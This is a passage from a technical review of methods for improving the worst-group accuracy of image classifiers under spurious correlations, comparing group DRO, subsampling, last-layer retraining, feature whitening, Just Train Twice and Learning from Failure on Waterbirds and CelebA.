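Idrissi and colleagues tuned every method the same amount. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and, for each method and dataset, tried 50 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). They ran each combination five times, for 360 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA. They chose the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

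| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5 ± 1.0% | 79.7 ± 3.7% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1 ± 0.7% | 82.9 ± 2.2% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4 ± 1.7% | 79.9 ± 3.3% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6% | 84.3 ± 1.8% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1% | 85.6 ± 2.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4% | 86.9 ± 1.1% |

Group subsampling was best on Waterbirds and group DRO on CelebA. The three methods with group labels didn't differ significantly on either dataset, but with five runs each, a real difference of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. In Sagawa and colleagues' earlier comparison, group reweighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, 3.4 and 5.6 points less than group DRO. They also tuned the adjustment for group size, which Idrissi and colleagues don't list among their settings. That could account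 for part of the disagreement.

Subsampling was also less sensitive to regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for group subsampling, 12 for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO (averages over these two datasets and two text datasets). The best reweighted model on Waterbirds used the strongest weight decay they tried and stopped after about three epochs. By then, training would have used only about 64% of the landbirds on land, but each waterbird on land about 64 times. Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting with early stopping is therefore partly a form of subsampling.

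They recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it is faster. An epoch took a median of 5 minutes with subsampling, compared with 39 for group DRO. Subsampling is faster on CelebA, but this is doubtful on Waterbirds, where the best subsampled model needed about 175 passes over its 224 images, or 39,000 image presentations. The best group DRO model needed six passes over 4,795 images, or 29,000 presentations.

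### Why do ERM baselines differ so much?

Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, which is unusually high. Sagawa and colleagues measured 60.0% with standard settings and 63.7% after tuning, and *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports 57.3% from a single run. How useful group DRO looks depends largely on the baseline, since its advantage over ERM is 27.7 points in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison and 1.6 points in Idrissi and colleagues'.

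Early stopping can't explain most of the difference. Stopping after one epoch made ERM much worse, presumably because the network had mainly learned the background by then. Choosing the best epoch on the validation set is more useful, but Sagawa and colleagues did this too, while varying the penalty, and gained only 3.7 points over their standard settings. Idrissi and colleagues' best ERM runs stopped late, after 257 epochs on average.

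The remaining 22 points probably come from settings that Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely, such as the batch size. Their five best ERM configurations on Waterbirds used batches of only four images on average. Small batches make the gradient noisier, which can act as regularisation, but no experiment here isolates that effect. The fifth-best of the 50 combinations still reached 79.4%, so good settings were not especially rare.

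This tuning used group labels in the validation set, so a developer without any group labels should not expect 85.5%. Results tuned under different protocols also shouldn't appear in the same table without a warning. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists Idrissi and colleagues' 87.6% for group reweighting next to Sagawa and colleagues' 91.4% for group DRO. Under Idrissi and colleagues' protocol, group DRO was half a point worse than group reweighting, but readers of this table would conclude that it is clearly better. More broadly, *Contextures* (2025) describes a large empirical study that found reweighting no better than ERM on most real datasets and attributed earlier gains to poorly tuned ERM baselines.

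### Why can discarding data help?

Discarding 95% of the training set can reduce a classifier's worst-group error, even though more data normally makes classifiers more accurate. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* using extreme value theory, the study of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

Take two classes on a line, with the same bell-shaped distribution around different centres. The maximum-margin classifier puts its threshold halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes. These are the extreme values of the two samples, and a larger sample tends to have more extreme values. For $n$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the maximum is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the centre. With $p$ examples in the large class and $n_{\min}$ in the small one, the threshold therefore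 moves towards the small class by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{2\log p} - \sqrt{2\log n_{\min}}\right)$$

With 3,498 and 56 examples, the threshold shifts 0.6 standard deviations toward the small class, so new examples from that class fall on the wrong side more often. Cutting the large class to 56 examples moves the threshold back near the middle. If the distribution is uniform, its values have a fixed limit. Both samples come close to that limit, so the threshold hardly moves and discarding data doesn't help.

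With unbalanced groups, the direction of the boundary changes instead. Each group can be modelled as a round cloud of points, which the spurious attribute shifts sideways. If the majority cloud is wide enough to cover the minority cloud of the same class, the minority examples no longer affect the boundary, which then depends partly on the spurious feature. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that this happens when the radii differ by more than the distance between the two centres plus a small correction. With 3,498 and 56 normally distributed examples, the radii differ by about 1.2 standard deviations. Land and water backgrounds are probably further apart than that in a network's features, so the theorem may not cover Waterbirds, though a smaller tilt in the boundary is still possible.

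Chaudhuri and colleagues' theorems compare bounded distributions with ones like the normal distribution, whose tails statisticians call light. Their description of the result as one about "heavy tails" is therefore misleading, since they did not analyse heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, training a new final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The network's main features also didn't look uniformly distributed. This fits the theory, but they didn't vary the tails, so it is only weak evidence that tails are the cause.

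*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) takes a different approach and asks how well any method could do in the worst case. When class proportions change between training and test, the excess error over the best possible classifier is at least

$$\frac{1}{600}\, n_{\min}^{-1/3}$$

for some distributions. The bound depends only on the size of the minority, so extra majority examples can't lower it, while halving it takes eight times as many minority examples. Real problems may be easier than this worst case. Landbirds on land, for instance, can still teach a network what landbirds look like on water.

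### When does subsampling do harm?

Class subsampling can discard examples that a classifier needs. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that it lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but raised it on CelebA. The larger class in Waterbirds is landbirds, which includes the small group of landbirds on water. Cutting the class to 1,113 images leaves only about 56 of that group's 184 images. In CelebA, the only small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class. Class subsampling therefore keeps all 1,387 of their images, and their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

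When LaBonte and colleagues trained with class reweighting on CelebA for about three times as long as usual, worst-group accuracy fell until it was no better than without balancing. They think the network overfitted to the blond men, whose pictures it saw far more often than in ordinary training. Careful early stopping seemed to prevent the decline, which may be why Idrissi and colleagues got good results with the same method.

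LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. They first cut the larger class part of the way, for example to twice the size of the smaller one, and then sampled both classes equally often. On Waterbirds, cutting to twice the size leaves about 111 landbirds on water, instead of the 56 left by cutting to equal size. The combined method reached 81.1% there, compared with 79.9% for class reweighting. On CelebA, plain class subsampling remained best, at 74.1%. Larger pretrained models also tended to do better on the worst group with suitable class balancing, but often did no better or even worse without it.

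Balancing groups fails if they are based on the wrong attribute. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes chest X-ray classifiers that performed differently for men and women. Resampling the data by sex did not close the gap. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifiers used as signs of disease, were not equally common in men and women. When researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the classifiers did equally well for both sexes.

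## Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

On Waterbirds and CelebA, retraining the last layer is nearly enough. The earlier layers of a classification network turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The final linear layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features. After ordinary training on skewed data, the features often describe the bird well, but the final layer gives too much weight to those that describe the background. Retraining that layer on a few hundred pictures can correct the weights if the groups are balanced. This works less well if the network never learned the core feature, or if single features mix the object with its surroundings.

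### Features that the network has but barely uses

Kirichenko and colleagues made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures, and one with every bird on a plain grey background. They then used ERM to train an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each version. The table gives each model's worst-group accuracy on ordinary test pictures and on the same birds against grey.

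| Training pictures | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row had no training pictures that broke the correlation, and it did worse than guessing on one group. When the backgrounds were removed from the test pictures, it was almost as accurate as the network trained on grey backgrounds. It could tell the birds apart, but a conflicting background often outweighed the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a picture's score was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the background mostly adds a separate amount to the score, new last-layer weights can in principle remove it.

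The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned any link between birds and scenery. Yet it reached just 75.2% on ordinary pictures, about the same as the network trained with the 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery seems to disrupt classification by itself, so the difference between the two columns doesn't measure the shortcut alone.

The same thing happened when Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird was the spurious feature. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in the training data, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary pictures and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. In this dataset, the networks relied on whatever else correlated with the label, rather than on backgrounds in particular.

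### Where decoding fails

ImageNet contains many birds, so pretraining may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the test with networks that started from random weights. They used the Dominoes datasets, which resemble the digit-and-photograph pictures of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each picture shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the spurious feature. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck, depending on the dataset. When the top half matched the label in all training pictures, the networks relied on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

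Blacking out the top half can give a misleading measure of what such a network has learned, because an empty half looks more like a 1 than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used balanced data to fit a new linear classifier to the features from the network's last convolutional layer. If this classifier can predict the bottom half, the features must contain information about it. With a correlation of 95% or 99%, the classifier did almost as well as a network trained on the bottom half alone, for all three kinds of picture.

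With a perfect correlation, retraining the last layer worked well on the digits and the clothes but not on the cars and trucks. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on the top digits, then fitted a linear classifier to its features to predict the bottom half. The control reached 92.5% on digits, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on cars and trucks. The network trained on full pictures clearly beat the control only on digits, where it reached 99%. Features that are useful for any simple shape would therefore explain the clothes result just as well as features learned from the clothes.

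There is strong evidence that networks learn the core feature when the training data contain at least a few exceptions to the spurious correlation, as most real datasets do. Without any exceptions, whether they learn it depends on the task and on pretraining.

### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the decoding test into a training method, deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, skewed training set.
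2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
3. Take held-out pictures with group labels, keep all those from the smallest group, and draw equally many from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen features of these pictures.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random draws, ten fits in all, and average the weights.

If $h(x)$ is the list of features for picture $x$ and $\hat{D}$ is the balanced set, each fit solves

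$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{|\hat{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \hat{D}} \ell\big(w\cdot h(x) + b,\; y\big) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. A restriction like this is necessary because there is so little data. The smallest validation group of Waterbirds has 133 pictures, so each fit uses 532 pictures, 133 from each of the four groups, to find weights for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it on half of the validation set and then refitted on all of it.

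| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Deep feature reweighting matches group DRO with far fewer group labels, and fitting takes minutes at most. But the comparison isn't quite even, because deep feature reweighting trains on validation images that group DRO uses only for tuning. On Waterbirds, these include 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set contains. A competing method that also trains on the labelled validation set reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA.

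The new layer should be trained on pictures that the network hasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing training pictures worked significantly worse. This is probably because the network already fits those pictures, including the exceptions it has memorised, so their features look more reliable than those of new pictures.

If the features from ordinary training (ERM) are good enough, training the whole network with a group-robust method should add little. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested this by retraining the last layer of networks trained each way. The ERM features were highly competitive with those from group-robust methods, so much of group DRO's benefit may come from its final layer.

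Kirichenko and colleagues also applied the method to ImageNet-9, the nine-class dataset with recombined objects and backgrounds. They froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and fitted a last layer for the nine classes on ordinary pictures. This classifier correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% of those on random backgrounds. Fitting the layer on pictures with random backgrounds instead raised accuracy on both, and also on objects pasted onto paintings, which were not used to fit the layer. When they added an equal number of ordinary pictures, accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only slightly.

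Some biases are harder to correct by retraining only the last layer. ImageNet classifiers tend to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the shape in 21.4% of such cases. Retraining its last layer on ImageNet pictures with the textures removed raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%.

### Does the last layer still have the information it needs?

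*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies deep feature reweighting to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the dataset have a coloured patch on the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. Le and colleagues created the missing group by pasting patches onto pictures of malignant lesions in the validation and test sets.

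| Group | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before retraining, so they report that worst-group accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8%. By the usual definition, it is 77.7% after retraining, because benign lesions without a patch now have the lowest accuracy.

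The patches probably didn't cause the original errors. If the network had associated patches with benign lesions, pasting one beside a malignant lesion should have lowered accuracy, but it made little difference (65.0% against 64.4%). A better explanation may be that malignant lesions were rare in training, with 1,914 pictures against 14,445. After retraining, the network recognised malignant lesions much more often when they had a patch. Only malignant pictures had pasted patches, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, a new shortcut introduced by the balanced data.

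Le and colleagues' more general objection is that a single feature can mix the object with the spurious cue. They mapped which parts of a picture activated each feature and found that some responded to the lesion, some to the patch, and some to both. One mixed feature focused on the lesion when there was no patch and on the patch when there was one. Retraining set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin lesions and 65% on Waterbirds, which removed many features but kept some of the mixed ones. A linear layer can cancel the patch's part of a feature if another feature measures the patch, but it can't recover information about the lesion that a feature loses when a patch appears. The evidence that this matters is a handful of activation maps, which Le and colleagues note may be inaccurate.

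Information could also disappear before the last layer, so Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, let the new classifier use features from every layer. They first fitted a linear classifier to all these features together on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They then kept the highest-scoring features and fitted a final classifier to those.

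Worst-group accuracy was higher than with ordinary deep feature reweighting on CelebA (88.6%, up from 86.0%) and on HAM10000, another set of skin-lesion photographs (69.7%, up from 67.3%), but lower on Waterbirds (90.9%, down from 92.8%). The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between runs, so only the CelebA gain is reasonably clear. Most of the selected features still came from the later layers. When Hameed and colleagues selected features on unbalanced data, more came from early layers, perhaps because strong spurious features are found there.

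Fitting a last layer on a pretrained network can give a worst-group accuracy of about 88% on Waterbirds. The dataset may leave little room for improvement because ImageNet pretraining already provides what the task needs. If so, success on Waterbirds is limited evidence that a method will work on tasks that look less like ImageNet.

### Why did retraining help on unbalanced data?

Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on data that breaks the background correlation, so the classifier relies less on the background. More surprisingly, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that retraining can help even when the data keeps its group imbalance. They split the training set at random, so both parts had the same group imbalance, then trained the network on one part and retrained the last layer on the other,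 balancing the classes but not the groups. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17% higher than with class-balanced ERM on the whole training set, with no extra data or labels. They called the gain a "free lunch" and did not explain it.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained why retraining the last layer on held-out pictures improves worst-group accuracy. In very long training, the features of all training pictures in a class can shrink towards one point, the class mean. Most waterbirds are pictured on water, so their mean would mainly reflect waterbirds on water, and the last layer would inherit that bias. The features of held-out pictures don't collapse. A last layer fitted to them would approach the maximum-margin classifier, which Chaudhuri and colleagues had linked to good worst-group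 accuracy under some conditions.

To test the first half of this explanation, Hill and colleagues measured

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\text{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ describes how much features vary within a class, $\Sigma_{\text{between}}$ describes how far apart the class means are, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. Collapse means this number goes to zero. The number dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual training. Its values on training and held-out pictures were within a factor of ten of each other.

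The second half also failed. A group's smallest margin on the held-out set predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the last layer hadn't reached the maximum-margin classifier. This is consistent with theory, because in the worst case the remaining difference shrinks only in proportion to $\log\log t / \log t$ after $t$ steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion reduces that expression from 0.19 to 0.12.

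Hill and colleagues then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the network's training and for the last layer, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the last layer's data were better balanced than the network's, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. In another experiment, with the datasets' usual proportions and no class balancing, retraining on equally skewed data gave no clear gain on any of four datasets.

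The earlier gains have different explanations on the two datasets. On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues' best-known result, 92.6% compared with 81.9% for class-balanced ERM, came from retraining on half of the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced by design. On CelebA, retraining reached 73.7% and the baseline 67.2%, but the baseline's accuracy had declined, as it can on that dataset during long training with class reweighting. A last layer on fixed features doesn't deteriorate this way, so retraining mostly recovered accuracy that a better form of class balancing would have given from the start.

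Group balance may not explain everything. On CelebA, removing examples from the larger class when training the network, then reweighting the classes when retraining the last layer, beat every version of ERM by more than one standard deviation, though with only three runs each. Hill and colleagues leave open why ordinary training learns core features at all, and how exactly a better-balanced set shifts the weights towards them.

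### Automatic feature reweighting

A developer can improve the balance of the retraining data without knowing which picture belongs to which group. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, train a network with ERM on 80% of the training set and retrain its last layer on the other 20%, giving each picture $i$ the weight

$$\mu_i = \frac{\beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}}{\sum_j \beta_{y_j}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_j}}$$

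Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct class, $\beta_y$ is one divided by the number of images in class $y$, and $\gamma$ sets how much extra weight badly predicted images get. A second penalty keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

A network that relies on the background gives low probabilities to the correct class mostly in the minority groups. Suppose it gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for every waterbird on water and 0.20 for every waterbird on land. With $\gamma = 4.4$, each picture of a waterbird on land gets $e^{4.4 \times 0.75} \approx 27$ times the weight of one on water. Waterbirds on water are 19 times as common, so the waterbirds on land get about 1.4 times as much weight in total. In the actual experiment on Waterbirds with this $\gamma$, the two majority groups received 23% and 31% of the weight and the two minority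 groups 15% and 31%, although the minority groups make up only 5% of the pictures. With $\gamma = 0$, the formula reduces to class balancing.

The first network must not have trained on the pictures it weights. It fits nearly all its training pictures, so it would give their correct labels probabilities close to 1, and the weights would hardly differ.

Qiu and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA. The procedure took only 6% longer than ERM on average. It needs some group labels to choose $\gamma$ and the penalty, but on Waterbirds five labelled pictures were enough for nearly the full gain. Deep feature reweighting did worse than ERM with those five because it overfitted to them. Every value of $\gamma$ tried between 0 and 30 improved on ERM. Very large values put nearly all the weight on the worst-predicted pictures, some of which may be mislabelled,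 since Waterbirds is known to contain labelling errors.

The result on CelebA is 6 points below deep feature reweighting because the weights don't balance the groups. The first network also misclassifies many blond women, who outnumber the blond men by more than ten to one and therefore receive most of the extra weight. With perfectly balanced weights on the same pictures, Qiu and colleagues reached 86%. They also trained a neural network to find the best weights from the first network's predictions and the class labels, but it couldn't balance the groups either. A different formula using the same inputs is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because it would give the same weight to a blond woman and a blond man whose predictions were equally bad.

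### Whitening the features

The methods so far change which pictures count most in fitting the last layer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) instead change the features in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. A retrained last layer is a linear probe, meaning a linear classifier fitted to a network's features. Whitening shifts and rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.

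The reason for doing this comes from the cost of large weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along direction $k$, and let $v_k$ be how much the classifier's output changes when a picture moves one standard deviation in that direction. The squared norm that the maximum-margin classifier minimises is then

$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Directions with a large variance therefore need smaller weights and are penalized less, the same advantage that the spurious feature had in the earlier linear model. Whitening removes this advantage by making every $\lambda_k$ equal to 1. The same argument applies to logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights.

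Standardisation, which scales each feature separately to variance 1, isn't enough. If hundreds of features all respond to water, they still add up to one direction with a large variance.

Holstege and colleagues fitted class-balanced probes to the features of fine-tuned networks, without group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over leaving them unprocessed and by 23.6 points over standardising them. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on a text dataset. Results were similar with a newer type of image network, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

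Whitening also improved deep feature reweighting and automatic feature reweighting on Waterbirds, but did not significantly improve either on CelebA. The Waterbirds setting was harder than usual because Holstege and colleagues used a validation set with the same skew as the training set. It had only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced fit could use at most 52 pictures. A preference for high-variance directions probably matters more with so few pictures than with the usual 532.

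The method assumes that spurious features vary more than core features. If the core feature varies more, whitening removes an advantage the classifier should have kept. Whitening can also magnify directions that are almost entirely noise, especially when there are about as many features as images. Holstege and colleagues reduce this risk by using a variance estimate that corrects extreme values.

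Even when the assumption holds, whitening removes only the effect of scale. Holstege and colleagues proved what a whitened classifier converges to in a model with one core feature, one spurious feature and more noise features than examples. Measured on a common scale, the weights of the core and spurious features approach

$$\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}$$

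where $\rho$ is the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each feature around its true value. With $\rho = 0.8$ and clean features ($\sigma^2 = 0.01$), the weights are 0.97 and 0.02, so the classifier almost ignores the background. With noisy features ($\sigma^2 = 1$), they are 0.40 and 0.24. The background then helps to predict the label in the training data whatever its scale, and the classifier continues to use it.

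## What can be done when nobody has labelled the groups?

Developers can guess the groups, usually from the mistakes of an ordinary classifier. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this can recover much of the worst-group accuracy that real group labels would give. But most published results still depend on group labels in the validation set, which developers use to choose settings. Most of the gain disappears without those labels.

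### Three uses of group labels

A developer can use group labels to train the whole network, to fit a small part of it, or to choose hyperparameters (settings such as training length or penalty strength). Group DRO and group reweighting need group labels for every training image, while deep feature reweighting needs them only for the images used to fit the last layer.

*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) uses a scheme similar to deep feature reweighting. It trains the network with ERM on one part of the data, then runs group DRO on only the last layer, using a separate part that has group labels. Since the last layer has few parameters, group DRO is less likely to overfit the small groups.

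All these methods also use group labels to choose hyperparameters, because measuring worst-group accuracy on the validation set requires them. Most methods described as working without group labels train without them but still use them to choose hyperparameters.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a very simple method of this kind:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, $T$.
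2. Collect the error set $E$, which contains every training example that this network misclassifies.
3. Train a new network with ERM, repeating each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times.

The second network therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

The method assumes that a briefly trained network has learned the shortcut but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions, so its errors are mostly minority examples. If the first network classified Waterbirds pictures by background alone, it would misclassify only the 240 minority pictures. Counting each of these 50 times would make them 12,000 of 16,555 effective examples, or about 72%.

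That factor is larger than necessary. Matching backgrounds are nineteen times as common as conflicting ones, so a factor of about 19 would remove the correlation. With the larger factor, about 90% of the effective pictures with water would show landbirds, so the background would again predict the label, but in reverse.

Liu and colleagues used the group labels afterwards to examine the real error set, which looked quite different. It contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the set, which implies a total of about 257 pictures. Their figures for the other groups imply that more than half of the set were waterbirds on water, which the background-only rule gets right. They suspect that the network misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class.

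The table shows how often each group would count with a factor of 50. The last column is an estimate from the published proportions.

| Group | Original training set | Ideal error set | Real error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3,498 | about 3,700 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 9,200 | about 3,600 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | about 7,700 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 2,800 | about 2,500 |

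With the real error set, waterbirds make up about 68% of the pictures with water and 40% of those with land, compared with 85% and 2% originally. The background still predicts the label, but much less well. The misclassified waterbirds on water help, because without them most pictures with water would show landbirds. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped every picture in the set for a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed, at 86%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups rather than by finding particularly instructive pictures.

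On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, it reached 81.1%, compared with 47.2% for ERM and 88.9% for group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4 points lower than ERM's on Waterbirds and 7.6 points lower on CelebA, at 88.0%.

Idrissi and colleagues found no such advantage over ERM when they tuned both methods equally. Just Train Twice reached 85.6% on Waterbirds, against 85.5% for ERM, and 75.6% on CelebA, against 79.7% for ERM. The CelebA runs had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so the method may not be worse than ERM, but there was no gain close to the original 34 points. Most of the disagreement comes from the ERM baseline, which was 32 points higher than in Liu and colleagues' comparison. Class reweighting, which also doesn't use group labels in training, reached 82.9% on CelebA and took about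 half as long per epoch.

### When the first network learns too much or too little

Liu and colleagues varied the length of the first training run on Waterbirds from 20 to 100 epochs. The final worst-group accuracy was high for 40 to 60 epochs and lower with shorter or longer runs. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions too, so the error set shrinks until it is empty and the second run is just ERM.

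If the first network trains too briefly, its errors have little to do with the background. In the extreme case, it might label every picture "landbird". The error set would then contain all the waterbirds, and the second run would balance the classes instead of the groups. The method can also fail if the first network learns the bird's shape well. Its remaining errors would then be blurred or mislabelled pictures, and repeating those 50 times could seriously harm the second network's training.

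In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) raise this as a general objection to two-stage methods. An error in the first stage carries over into the second, and the developer has to retune the first stage for every new dataset.

Liu and colleagues tried updating the error set as the second network trained on Waterbirds, retuning the other settings for each update interval. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, but only 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1% with updates every 20. Presumably, an exception drops out of the set once the network classifies it correctly, and the network can then start misclassifying it again.

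The same problem may affect conditional value at risk (CVaR), an older training objective that minimises the average loss on the worst-predicted share of the training examples. Training on it amounts to choosing a new error set at every step. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the error set in Just Train Twice, but their share of the CVaR examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%.

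### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks at the same time and deliberately make one of them biased. The biased network minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss

$$\ell_B = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that it gives to the correct class, and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss times $p_y^{\,q}$. With $q = 1$, the gradient for an example that the network already gets right with 90% probability is multiplied by 0.9, and for one at 10% by only 0.1. The network therefore concentrates on what it found easy at the start and mostly gives up on the exceptions.

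The other network trains with the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{\ell(f_B(x), y)}{\ell(f_B(x), y) + \ell(f_D(x), y)}$$

where $f_B$ is the biased network and $f_D$ the other one. Suppose $f_B$ gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 for a waterbird on land, and $f_D$ gives it 0.5. Their losses are 3.0 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. For a waterbird on water with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9, it is only 0.09.

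This method assumes that the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature and that the network learns it first. Nam and colleagues tested the assumption on coloured digits, 99% of which had the usual colour for their digit. Networks trained to name the digit were right 50.3% of the time when the colours no longer matched the digits, compared with 96.4% for networks trained on data without the correlation. The correlation barely affected networks trained to name the colour (99.97% against 100%).

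The background is less clearly the easier feature in Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, networks relied on the bird to classify the background. This may be one reason Learning from Failure reached only 78.0% on Waterbirds in Liu and colleagues' comparison. It reached a similar 77.2% on CelebA, but ERM scored far lower there.

The first network has to be biased enough. When Nam and colleagues trained it with the ordinary loss, it learned some of the digits' shapes as well as their colours, and the second network's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, about the same as with ERM.

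They also built a dataset of photographs in which each of six actions has a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall or vaulting against the sky. The training pictures all show the typical pairings, and the test pictures show others. The method raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.0%. The training set has no clear exceptions for the method to find and reweight, so it may have helped by giving more weight to pictures in which the setting is hard to see.

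### Inferring environments from a biased model

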